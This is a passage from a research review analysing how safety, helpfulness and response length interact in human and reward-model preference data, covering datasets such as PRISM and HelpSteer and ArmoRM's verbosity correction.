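The lower part of the table shows that disagreements over safety refusals or how to refuse were fairly common in MultiPref but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, as expected after NVIDIA removed unsafe content. People can disagree considerably when they have a safety question to judge. The weighted kappa for overall preference was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2 before filtering for disagreement, so MultiPref's judgements were noisier or more personal, even though two of the four people who judged each comparison were experts.

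Some of the disagreement may come from careless annotation. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a training method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. On MultiPref, it rated most annotators as reliable and gave less weight to a smaller group. It also gave better results than standard preference training. However, because the method learns from what most labels have in common, it probably also gives low weight to annotators with unusual but consistent standards, so a low weight could reflect either carelessness or a minority view.

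The evidence suggests that much of the disagreement about overall quality reflects real differences in taste. There is too little evidence to say whether the same is true of disagreement about harmlessness.

### When only safety favours the other response

HUMAINE, a newer collection of human judgements, has far more comparisons. People in the UK and US compared chatbots on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and "Trust, Ethics & Safety", and then chose an overall winner. Pan and colleagues used 30,425 of these comparisons to test rules for combining the criteria, and their counts show how safety relates to the other judgements.

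In 756 comparisons, or 2.5%, three criteria favoured one chatbot and the fourth favoured the other. The fourth criterion was safety in 238 of them, interaction in 216, communication in 208 and task performance in 94. Safety differed from the other three most often, though only slightly more often than interaction, and did so in just 0.8% of all comparisons.

These cases also show how much safety counts in the final choice. Subtracting the totals for two of the tested rules gives a result the paper doesn't report separately. When safety alone favoured one chatbot and the person named a winner, that chatbot won in 14 of 225 cases (6.2%). When one of the other criteria alone favoured a chatbot, that chatbot won in 14 of 498 (2.8%). People may give safety slightly more weight than other criteria, but it seldom outweighed the other three combined. With only 14 cases on each side, the difference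 could be partly chance. The safety criterion also covers trust, so a person might have been thinking of a doubtful claim rather than a danger.

### What PRISM's sliders measure

PRISM's participants chose their own topics, as people do in ordinary conversations, but 61% of the conversations were deliberately about personal values or controversial issues. Kirk and colleagues told the models to answer in about 50 words so that length would not influence preferences. Differences in length should therefore affect safety ratings less in PRISM than in most other datasets.

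After each conversation, participants used sliders from 1 to 100 to rate the response they had liked best in the opening turn. They rated how well it did on each attribute, and then how important each attribute had been in choosing it over the others:

| Question | Safety, mean | Safety, standard deviation | Helpfulness, mean | Helpfulness, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well did the response perform? | 85.1 | 19.3 | 81.5 | 21.9 |
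| How important was this to the choice? | 72.1 | 27.8 | 82.5 | 20.0 |

Participants considered the responses very safe, but safety mattered less to their choice than helpfulness did. Kirk and colleagues report that performance and importance ratings were strongly correlated for most attributes, but much less so for safety. They suggest that being safer may only weakly influence whether people choose a model. Another possible explanation is that all the responses on offer were safe, so even people who care a great deal about safety had no reason to pick one over another on that basis. What people said they valued in a survey was also only weakly linked to what they rated later, and Kirk and colleagues suggest this may be because their conversations didn't raise any safety concerns.

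The standard deviation for safety is nearly as large as the one for helpfulness, but this doesn't rule out range restriction, because safety ratings can vary even when the responses are equally safe. Participants had no numbers to guide them and no guidelines on what makes a response safe, so one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 95. Kirk and colleagues found spikes in the overall scores at 1, 50 and 100, where people had dragged the slider to an end or not moved it. Participants could also mark an attribute as not applicable, and in 1,824 of the 8,011 conversations they left out at least one performance rating. Others with nothing to say about safety may have given a high score instead.

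The published correlations don't resolve this because they compare people rather than responses. Kirk and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings over all of that person's conversations before computing the correlations. Averaging removes much of the difference between responses but keeps each person's habits in using the rating slider. Someone who rates everything generously will have high averages for both safety and helpfulness, which raises the correlation between them. Kirk and colleagues describe fluency, factuality and helpfulness as strongly related and don't include safety in that group.

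Rating only the preferred response pushes it down. Suppose that helpfulness and safety are unrelated among the responses to a prompt, and that a participant picks the response with the highest overall score out of four. A response can win by being very helpful or by being very safe, so the winners that are less safe tend to be more helpful. If both attributes follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the overall score is $aH + bS$ with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, the correlation among the winners is

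$$r = \frac{-ab\,k}{\sqrt{(1 - a^2 k)(1 - b^2 k)}}$$

where $k$ is the share of the variance in overall scores that disappears when only the best of four remains, about 0.51. With equal weights, the correlation is −0.34. If helpfulness accounts for 90% of the variance in the overall score and safety for 10%, it is −0.21. Differences between prompts and between participants would dilute the effect in PRISM, but the example shows that a negative correlation among preferred responses can appear where no trade-off exists. With one bias pushing up and another pushing down, even an exact figure from PRISM would be hard to interpret.

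### Open Assistant and the effect of rare labels

Unlike the other datasets, Open Assistant consists mostly of responses written by people. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) describe how more than 13,000 volunteers wrote prompts and replies, ranked the replies and labelled messages, producing 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The volunteers rated quality, creativity, humour, violence and rudeness on a five-point scale, and gave yes-or-no labels for things like hate speech and sexual content.

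In the HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues report how some of these labels correlate with quality, which they consider the closest equivalent to helpfulness:

| Label | Correlation with quality | Mean (0 to 4) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.34 | 1.58 | 1.06 |
| Humour | −0.10 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that creativity and humour can improve a response but aren't essential to it, and sometimes make it worse. The correlations are pooled across prompts, so they also depend on what people asked for. A joke helps when someone requests one but distracts in an answer to a tax question, and these effects can nearly cancel out in the pooled data.

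The same table has no figure for toxicity, although Wang and colleagues used a toxicity label from Open Assistant in training. Any such correlation would probably be small, whatever people think of toxic messages, because few of them remain. For a yes-or-no label that applies to a share $p$ of messages, the correlation with quality is

$$r = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{s}\,\sqrt{p(1 - p)}$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_0$ are the average quality of messages with and without the label, and $s$ is the standard deviation of quality over all messages, which is 0.99 in Open Assistant. Suppose that toxic messages score two full points lower on the five-point scale, an enormous gap. If they make up 1% of the data, the correlation is −0.20. If they make up 0.1%, it is −0.06, which looks like no relation at all.

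Volunteers flagged unsuitable messages and moderators deleted some of them, which made toxic messages rarer. Kilcher and colleagues compared 3,422 deleted messages with 71,359 retained ones using Detoxify, an automatic toxicity detector. The average obscenity score was 1.97% for deleted messages and 0.57% for retained ones, and the average score for sexually explicit content was 1.39% and 0.18%. Most of the deleted messages were not toxic, and they note that factual mistakes and poor grammar were other possible reasons for removal. Moderation therefore removed both toxic messages and low-quality ones. If many were both, the retained data will understate how closely safety and quality are related.

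## Length, refusal and style as confounds

Length is the most obvious possible confound in helpfulness and safety ratings. Instructions for picking a lock can run to several paragraphs, while a refusal takes one sentence, so on risky prompts longer responses will tend to be both more helpful and less safe. Whether length is a confound here depends on why longer responses get different ratings.

### Why longer responses get different ratings

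A longer response may contain more useful detail. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides response quality into desirability, which concerns trustworthiness and is independent of length, and "information mass", which depends on length. Length may also sway raters directly, if they take a long answer as a sign of effort or expertise even when the extra text is padding. On dangerous prompts, length may mainly reflect whether the model complied or refused.

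| Why longer responses get different ratings | What controlling for length removes | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| They contain more useful detail | A real difference in helpfulness | Add information without adding length |
| Length sways raters | A bias | Add padding without adding information |
| They comply where shorter ones refuse | A real conflict between helpfulness and safety | Compare refusals only with other refusals |

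All of these can be true of the same dataset, and each can produce the same correlations between length, helpfulness and safety.

### What a regression can separate

The usual way to control for length in preference data is a logistic regression. Let $\Delta s$ be the difference between two responses in safety rating and $\Delta L$ the difference in length. The regression estimates

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)} = \beta_s\,\Delta s + \beta_L\,\Delta L$$

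The coefficient $\beta_s$ describes how safety relates to preference when the two responses are equally long. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses this kind of regression, controlling for the difference in word count, to estimate how much more often a response wins when it has a particular feature.

If safety and preference are still related at equal length, then length isn't the whole explanation. If the relation disappears, the regression doesn't show why. A partial correlation with invented numbers makes the problem clear. Suppose that, on a set of dangerous prompts, helpfulness and safety correlate at −0.30, helpfulness and length at +0.60, and safety and length at −0.50. The partial correlation between helpfulness and safety, controlling for length, is

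$$r_{HS \cdot L} = \frac{-0.30 - (0.60)(-0.50)}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.60^2)(1 - 0.50^2)}} = \frac{0}{0.69} = 0$$

The negative correlation between helpfulness and safety has disappeared, possibly because raters give long answers extra credit for helpfulness and also find more in them to object to. In that case, the conflict between the two attributes was an artefact of length.

But the same numbers could come from a real conflict between helpfulness and safety. Suppose every response either complies in 300 words or refuses in 30, and complying makes a response more helpful but less safe. Responses of the same length then either all comply or all refuse, so holding length fixed removes the only comparison in which helpfulness and safety conflict.

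In practice, length identifies refusals imperfectly. The better it identifies them, the more of the real trade-off between helpfulness and safety is removed by controlling for length. Suppose compliance correlates at +0.60 with helpfulness and −0.50 with safety, and is the only reason that helpfulness, safety and length are related. The raw correlation between helpfulness and safety is then −0.30. Controlling for length changes it to −0.18 if compliance correlates at 0.7 with length, −0.08 at 0.9, and zero at 1.

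Adding refusal to the regression doesn't solve this. The regression then measures whether helpfulness and safety conflict among responses that all comply or all refuse. That is useful to know, but we learn little from it about the choice between complying and refusing.

A regression can also get the effect of length wrong. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early attempt to adjust for length, fitted a logistic regression to the ratio of the two responses' lengths, then predicted the win rate for responses of equal length. The paper warns that this works only if the regression captures the true relation between length and preference, which differs between prompts. In *Search Arena* (2025), where users compared AI systems that search the web, the coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but 0.156 for factual look-ups, so applying the overall coefficient to a factual question would overcorrect.

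Longer responses also tend to have other features, such as headings and lists. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) therefore estimates the effects of length, formatting and language together for Compar:IA, a French government-backed site where people vote between models. It also tests whether adjusting for these effects brings the model ranking closer to outside measures of capability.

### Earlier findings on length

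Researchers noticed early on that annotators tend to prefer longer responses. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures from Singhal and colleagues showing that annotators favoured the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. That converts to a correlation of only 0.12 to 0.26 between length and preference, but the scores of reward models trained on such data are much more strongly linked to length. Verbosity ratings had a similarly weak relation to helpfulness in HelpSteer, and almost none in HelpSteer2.

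For some time, researchers mainly asked how to remove the effect of length, for example by subtracting a penalty for verbosity, as the reward model ArmoRM does. More recently, they have asked how much of the effect to remove. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that the true correlation between length and preference may not be zero, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which Bu and colleagues tested two ways of weakening the link between length and a reward model's scores. Both made the model worse at predicting human preferences overall and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

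*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes the narrower standard that verbosity alone should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. It tests this on school mathematics questions because a correct answer can be short or very long.

*Patterning in Practice* tested a way to reduce a reward model's bias toward longer, formatted responses. It used RM-Bench, a benchmark in which each response comes in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. The model chose the correct response 87.6% of the time when that response had the more elaborate style, and 42.4% of the time when the incorrect response did. Reweighting the training data to reduce the bias changed these figures to 73.6% and 56.6%, with almost no change in overall accuracy.

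However, accuracy fell sharply on prompts that look unsafe but deserve an answer. The correct response to these prompts is usually an answer and the wrong one a refusal. Refusals are usually shorter, so length is a valid clue, and a model that has learned to discount length will make more mistakes. The researchers traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs.

### Clinicians' preferences and their safety ratings

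The largest study to collect preferences and safety ratings from the same experts is *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026). It covers 26,804 comparisons by at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries. The clinicians read responses from 13 language models to 9,236 medical prompts in 76 specialties. They chose the better of two responses without knowing which models had written them, and scored responses from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other criteria. A score of −2 means dangerous or seriously misleading, and Elhassan and colleagues count any score of −1 or below as a failure.

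They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, and describe the association between the two as negative. Their own coefficients mostly don't support the second claim. The table gives the rank correlations between how strongly clinicians preferred the models and how well the models scored, along with failure rates:

| Measure | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of preference with accuracy | 0.62 | 0.01 |
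| Correlation of preference with harmlessness | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| Failure rate, accuracy | 24.1% | 49.6% |
| Failure rate, harmlessness | 22.6% | 49.7% |

Only one of the four correlations is negative, at −0.14. With about a dozen models, a rank correlation weaker than roughly ±0.59 can't be distinguished from chance, so this is no evidence of a negative relation. A chart in the paper shows a correlation of −0.61 between preference and the harmlessness failure rate. But the scores the paper lists for 12 of the models give about −0.06, so the −0.61 is probably a mistake or comes from different data.

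Preference and harmlessness look almost unrelated across models. The model clinicians liked best had the highest listed failure rate on harmlessness (18.0%), while their second favorite had one of the lowest (7.2%). This comparison is weak evidence because the models answered different questions. Models that can read images got more of the difficult cases, such as interpreting heart traces, where 89.9% of responses failed on accuracy or harmlessness.

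Hard cases may also explain why long responses failed about twice as often as short ones, since complicated cases tend to need long answers. The harmlessness failure rates in both columns are higher than every listed model's rate, which suggests that they come from a different sample or were counted differently.

### What the individual votes show

The individual votes are better evidence, because each one compares two responses to the same prompt. For 5,168 comparisons, Elhassan and colleagues had complete data on the preferred and rejected responses. Their published rates imply the following split:

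| Score of the preferred response | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other response | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| Equal | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower than the other response | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues stress that the preferred response was no safer in 46.0% of votes, but in most of those votes the two responses had the same safety score. When the safety scores differed, clinicians preferred the less safe response only 6.9% of the time, which converts to a correlation of 0.86 between preference and harmlessness. When the accuracy scores differed, they preferred the less accurate response 3.3% of the time, which converts to a correlation of 0.93.

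When clinicians compared responses to the same prompt, their preferences and safety ratings agreed closely. A halo effect probably accounts for some of this, since the same clinician chose the response and scored it. As in PKU-SafeRLHF, the better of two responses can still be dangerous, but the votes provide no evidence that clinicians tend to prefer unsafe answers.

Winning responses were systematically longer than losing ones. To find out how much this mattered, Elhassan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each of three groups of features and another for all three combined. They measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 for a model that predicts no better than guessing and approaches 1 as predictions become perfect.

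| Features in the regression | Pseudo-$R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness scores | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusal and escalation (such as referring the patient for urgent care) | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

Safety still mattered after controlling for length and cautious behaviour. Adding accuracy and harmlessness to the other features raised the pseudo-$R^2$ from about 0.59 to 0.731. Length, clarity and completeness added about 0.18 to what accuracy and harmlessness explained. Most of the explained variation, about 0.41, was shared by the two groups. These differences are only a rough guide because pseudo-$R^2$ doesn't divide neatly between features. Elhassan and colleagues published no coefficient for harmlessness in the full model, so the size of its remaining effect on votes is unknown.

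Their interpretation that surface features outweigh safety seems too strong. They base it on the slightly better fit of length, clarity and completeness, but completeness is hardly a surface feature in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can harm a patient. The clinicians also rated clarity and completeness themselves, so a halo effect could link these ratings to their preferences, much as GPT-4o's style ratings rose and fell with its correctness ratings. Length is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, and the researchers didn't report how well it predicts preferences by itself.

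In both short and long medical cases, fewer than 2% of responses were refusals and fewer than 2% were escalations. Behaviour that rare can't explain many votes, however strongly clinicians feel about it, so the tiny figure for refusal and escalation doesn't mean that clinicians were indifferent to caution.

### Longer and shorter refusals

If length affects safety ratings only because short responses are usually refusals, length should not affect the ratings of refusals. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues provide a way to test this in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (November 2026). They trained three versions of a small model, Llama-3-8B, to refuse harmful requests in different ways. They gave each version the same 520 harmful requests, and a language model scored the responses from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful).

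Among the 998 refusals, longer ones had slightly higher harm scores. The correlation was 0.208, so length accounted for about 4% of the variation in those scores. This effect depends on very few responses, because all but about 37 of the refusals (96.3%) got the safest possible score.

| What the model learned from | Refusals | Average words | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal sentences | 315 | 17 | 1.09 |
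| Another model's usual responses | 331 | 26 | 1.05 |
| Explanations of why the request is harmful | 352 | 71 | 1.09 |

Refusals in the last row were about four times as long as those in the first, but no more harmful on average. The correlation must therefore come mostly from differences among refusals by the same version. A longer refusal has more room for a detail that the judge considers harmful, though the researchers didn't examine this. They did compare terse refusals with padded ones that added no content, and the judge gave both the safest score.

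These results are evidence that judges don't mistake length for safety. They don't contradict the clinical study, since a longer response can win more votes and also contain more content that might be harmful. But the judge was a language model and the responses were limited to 100 tokens, so people reading full-length answers may react differently.

### Matching responses by length

Another way to control for length is to compare only responses that are about equally long. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) did this in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, a study of how much safety training reduces helpfulness in different languages. They compared four models with copies whose weights they had altered to suppress refusals, using prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. They measured this reduction in each language by how often a judge, GPT-5-mini,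 found the altered copy's response more helpful.

Yoon and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only pairs in which neither response was more than about 1.5 times as long as the other, which kept 66% of the pairs. The table shows the average cost in five other languages minus the cost in English, in percentage points:

| Model | All pairs | Pairs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +19.3 | +13.3 |
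| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Matching by length reduced the difference by about 30% for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, the two models with a clearly higher penalty outside English. Yoon and colleagues conclude that length explains part of the difference and that a substantial part has other causes.

It is less clear whether the missing 30% was bias. In English, responses from Gemma 3's altered copy were typically only 71% as long as the original model's, while in the other languages the lengths were about equal. If the judge favours longer answers, the original model had an advantage only in English, and matching correctly removed it. But matching also excludes most pairs in which one model answered fully and the other refused in a sentence. Those refusals matter to users, so excluding them would make the difference between languages look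 smaller than it is.

Refusals did not account for all of the helpfulness lost to safety training. On the hardest prompts, differences in refusal rates between languages closely followed differences in this loss. On the other two sets of prompts, refusal rates differed much less than the loss did. When both models complied, the judge most often preferred a response because it was more practical or more comprehensive. A control for refusal alone would therefore miss part of safety training's effect on helpfulness, and a control for length might remove some of it.

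### Refusal and tone in human preferences

An analysis of Anthropic's helpful and harmless data seems to suggest that none of these features matters much. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, compared the responses that crowdworkers preferred with those they rejected:

| Feature | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 956 characters | 940 characters |
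| Median length | 739 characters | 716 characters |
| Refusal rate | about 72–73% | about 72–73% |

Preference barely correlated with positive sentiment (0.017) or polite phrases (−0.007). Oprea and Bâra conclude that length, refusal, sentiment and politeness each have a weak effect alone but may matter in combination. Adding length to a reward model that already used the text raised its ROC-AUC, a measure of how well it separates preferred from rejected responses, from 0.74 to 0.77. Adding refusal instead raised it to 0.76.

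The effects may be stronger than they look. A refusal rate above 70% isn't plausible when more than half of the conversations are ordinary requests for help. The dataset stores each response with the conversation that preceded it, and some of the measurements may have included that shared text. This would make the two groups look more alike on refusal, sentiment and politeness, but would not change the 16-character difference in length.

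The analysis also pools the helpful and harmless parts of the data. Crowdworkers may favour longer answers when they want help and shorter ones when the alternative is a harmful explanation. If so, the two effects could nearly cancel out.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) re-analyses PRISM and avoids the pooling problem by comparing responses to the same prompt. It covers 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 participants. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly related to the ratings as text measures designed to capture the attributes in PRISM's survey, such as factuality and safety. This was true even though PRISM's 50-word instruction left less room for length to matter. However, the text measures may be poor at capturing factuality or safety. Participants who cared more about an attribute favoured models that other people rated highly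 on it, but not responses that scored higher on the corresponding text measure.

Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight when rating, even if they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. At least part of the effect of length therefore reflects what people say they want, so treating all of it as bias and correcting for it would remove some of their actual preferences.

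## How ArmoRM separates verbosity from other scores

Developers can correct for length in the reward model itself, not only when analyzing data, so that an assistant trained on its scores gains less from padding its answers. ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 heads, does this by subtracting a multiple of predicted verbosity from its other scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. (This is not the Wang of the HelpSteer papers.) They wanted people to be able to see what contributes to a score. If 60% of a response's score came from its length, a developer could see that and change the weights.

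### Nineteen heads from eight datasets

ArmoRM starts from a version of the language model Llama 3 8B that a team including most of the same researchers had already trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the language model computes a long list of numbers, $f(x,y)$, that summarises the text. Each reward head multiplies these numbers by its own weights $w_i$ and adds up the results. Training looks for the weights that minimise the squared error between the heads' scores and the ratings $t_i$:

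$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{i \in O(x,y)} \left( w_i^\top f(x,y) - t_i \right)^2$$

$O(x,y)$ is the set of attributes for which the response has a rating. A HelpSteer response has ratings for five of the 19 heads, so it adds nothing to the error of the other 14. Wang and colleagues rescale the ratings to lie between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Examples | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
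| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | safety (safe or unsafe) |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | one quality score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | one score from a language model judge |
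| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | none of its own (shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following head) |

Helpfulness appears twice because Wang and colleagues kept similar attributes apart when different raters had judged them under different guidelines.

ArmoRM's training updated only the heads, not the language model. The heads share no weights, so training them amounts to 19 separate regressions. The verbosity head is trained only on HelpSteer and the safety head only on BeaverTails, and no training example has both ratings. A correlation between the two heads' scores therefore depends on the features the heads share and the responses chosen for scoring, and does not summarize how any rater judged both attributes.

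### The gating network and the weighted sum

To rank responses, ArmoRM has to turn 19 scores into one. Fixed weights would be too rigid, Wang and colleagues argue, because safety should count for a lot when a prompt could easily draw an unsafe response and for little when a student wants help with mathematics. They therefore added a gating network, which reads the prompt and sets the weights. If $a_i(x)$ is the network's raw output for head $i$, the weight of that head is

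$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{a_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{a_j(x)}}$$

All the weights are positive and they add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y)$$

where $r'_i$ is the score from head $i$ after the verbosity correction. Two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights, because the gating network doesn't read the response.

Wang and colleagues trained the gating network on preference pairs from ten datasets, including Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and a release of PKU-SafeRLHF. They used the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores multiplied by a learned number $\beta$, which starts at 100. The multiplier is needed because the scores lie so close together. For a response that leads by 0.05, setting $\beta = 100$ raises the predicted chance of winning from 51% to more than 99%.

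The weights are harder to interpret than the names of the heads suggest. In the model's documentation, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for synonyms of "beautiful", where the largest weight, 0.199, goes to code complexity. The gating network is trained to predict preferences, and nothing in its training requires it to give weight only to heads that are relevant to the prompt.

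### Why positive weights pass verbosity on

Wang and colleagues observed that most heads correlate strongly with verbosity, though they published no coefficients. In HelpSteer, the human ratings of helpfulness and verbosity correlated at only 0.256. Heads might correlate more strongly than ratings for at least two reasons. A head can learn only the predictable part of a rating, so its scores leave out much of the random variation between annotators, which weakens correlations. The underlying language model may also contribute. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tested ten leading reward models and found a strong length bias in eight, including FsfairX, from which ArmoRM started.

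Write $v$ for the score from the verbosity head. For any fixed set of weights, the covariance of the uncorrected sum with verbosity is

$$\text{Cov}\Big(\sum_i g_i r_i,\; v\Big) = \sum_i g_i\, \text{Cov}(r_i, v)$$

If the covariances on the right are positive, positive weights cannot make them cancel, so the gating network can only shift weight towards heads that are less related to verbosity. Averaging heads can even increase the correlation with verbosity. Suppose two heads have the same spread, correlate at 0.50 with each other and each correlate at 0.60 with verbosity. Their average correlates with verbosity at $0.60/\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.69, because averaging cancels some of what is particular to each head and keeps what they share.

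A negative weight on verbosity would solve the problem, and the best-performing weights for the HelpSteer2 reward model included a verbosity weight of −0.40. ArmoRM's gating network can't produce negative weights, so ArmoRM has to correct for verbosity before weighting the scores.

### Deriving the penalty

ArmoRM replaces each score $r$ with

$$r' = r - \lambda v$$

and sets $\lambda$ separately for each head so that $r'$ has no correlation with $v$. For the Pearson correlation, this takes one line of algebra. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between $r$ and $v$, and let $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_v$ be their standard deviations. Then

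$$\text{Cov}(r', v) = \text{Cov}(r, v) - \lambda\,\text{Var}(v) = \rho\,\sigma_r \sigma_v - \lambda \sigma_v^2$$

which is zero when

$$\lambda = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_r}{\sigma_v}$$

This is the slope of the straight line that best predicts $r$ from $v$. With $\rho = 0.6$, $\sigma_r = 0.1$ and $\sigma_v = 0.2$, the penalty is $0.6 \times 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.3$.

Suppose response A scores 0.70 on helpfulness and 0.60 on verbosity, while response B scores 0.66 and 0.40. The correction subtracts 0.3 times the verbosity score from the helpfulness score, which leaves A with $0.70 - 0.18 = 0.52$ and B with $0.66 - 0.12 = 0.54$, so B now scores higher. The correction also removes 36% of the variance in the helpfulness scores (the square of their 0.6 correlation with verbosity), whether that variance came from bias or from useful detail.

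ArmoRM uses the Spearman correlation, which has no such formula because it depends on ranks. Ranks stay the same as $\lambda$ changes until two responses tie and then swap places. A and B swap at $\lambda = 0.04/0.20 = 0.2$, and a large dataset has many such crossing points. Raising $\lambda$ can only move the wordier response of a pair below the other, so the Spearman correlation falls in steps. A computer can find the right value by trying one $\lambda$, checking the sign of the correlation and narrowing the interval, although the correlation may go from positive to negative without ever being exactly zero. The Pearson formula gives a sensible starting point.

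Putting the corrected scores into the weighted sum shows what the penalties amount to:

$$R = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i - \Lambda(x)\, v, \qquad \Lambda(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, \lambda_i$$

The separate penalties combine into a single deduction for verbosity, whose size depends on the prompt. In the synonyms example, the final coefficient on the verbosity head is −0.109. One extra point of verbosity on HelpSteer's 0-to-4 scale is 0.2 on ArmoRM's scale, so it would lower the final score by about 0.022 if nothing else changed.

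### Data on which the correlation is not zero

Wang and colleagues set each $\lambda$ once, using responses from UltraFeedback. On other responses, the same $\lambda$ can be too small or too large. The head from the example has $\lambda = 0.3$. On a dataset with the same standard deviations but a correlation with verbosity of only 0.30, the right penalty would be 0.15. A penalty of 0.3 would change the correlation from +0.30 to −0.30, so the bias would be as strong as before but favour terse answers.

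*One Bias After Another* tests another type of length correction on RewardBench 2, data the researchers had not used to fit it. The correction raised one reward model's Spearman correlation with length from 0.369 to 0.441. For a second model, the change was not significant.

Even on UltraFeedback, a score can have zero correlation with verbosity over all responses and still correlate with it among responses to the same prompt. Suppose an extra unit of verbosity goes with 0.5 extra units of helpfulness within prompts but only 0.1 between prompts, and that verbosity varies as much within prompts as between them. The pooled slope is then 0.3, so ArmoRM would subtract 0.3 and leave a slope of 0.2 in within-prompt comparisons, which are the ones that matter for training. A weighted sum of corrected scores is guaranteed to have zero correlation with verbosity only if the correlations are Pearson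 and the weights are fixed. ArmoRM's gating network changes the weights from prompt to prompt, so the guarantee fails even with Pearson correlations.

Training an assistant on the scores then changes its responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* includes a proof that evaluations on a fixed dataset can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another feature. The researchers also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a reward with a fixed deduction per token. Its responses became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, neither of which happened without the deduction. The experiment shows why a correlation of zero before training isn't enough to rule out bias afterwards. It penalised token count, though, so it doesn't show that ArmoRM's penalty has the same side effects. The researchers also reviewed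 30 published methods for correcting such biases, and none came with the evidence needed to rule out this kind of shift.

### Predicted verbosity and useful detail

ArmoRM penalises predicted verbosity rather than length, and HelpSteer's annotators judged verbosity relative to the prompt. A corrected score can therefore have no correlation with verbosity and still correlate with length. If helpfulness correlates at 0.60 with both verbosity and length, and verbosity and length correlate at 0.70, the corrected helpfulness score still correlates with length at $(0.60 - 0.60 \times 0.70)/0.80$, or about 0.23. Some of this remaining correlation may be desirable, since it includes length that the user asked for.

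The verbosity prediction can also be wrong. In the synonyms example, ArmoRM predicted 1.30 and the human rating was 2. One example isn't enough to tell how typical this error is. The verbosity head was trained on HelpSteer responses of about 500 characters, all written by a single model, so its scores for much longer answers are extrapolations.

Like controlling for length, the penalty can remove real differences in helpfulness. Suppose a one-unit increase in verbosity raises a score by 0.3, of which 0.2 is bias and 0.1 reflects details that users need. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.3$ because it depends only on the total, so ArmoRM would undervalue useful detail by 0.1 per unit of verbosity. For a head that correlates negatively with verbosity, as a safety head might if most safe responses were short refusals, $\lambda$ is negative and the correction adds points for verbosity.

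### Fitting a curve instead of a line

A straight-line penalty can also miss a relation. If scores rise with verbosity up to some point and then fall symmetrically, the correlation and $\lambda$ are both zero, so ArmoRM makes no correction even though verbosity strongly affects the scores.

Huang and colleagues allow for a nonlinear relationship and use length in characters instead of predicted verbosity. They assume that a reward model's score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias at a given length, they fit a line to the scores of responses of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight, and take the line's value at that length. They repeat this for every response and subtract the estimated bias from its score, without retraining the reward model.

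They tested it on RewardBench with 33 reward models. The table gives the average strength of the Spearman correlation between score and length, ignoring its sign:

| Correction | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| None | 0.293 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.001 per character | 0.209 |
| Local regression | 0.023 |

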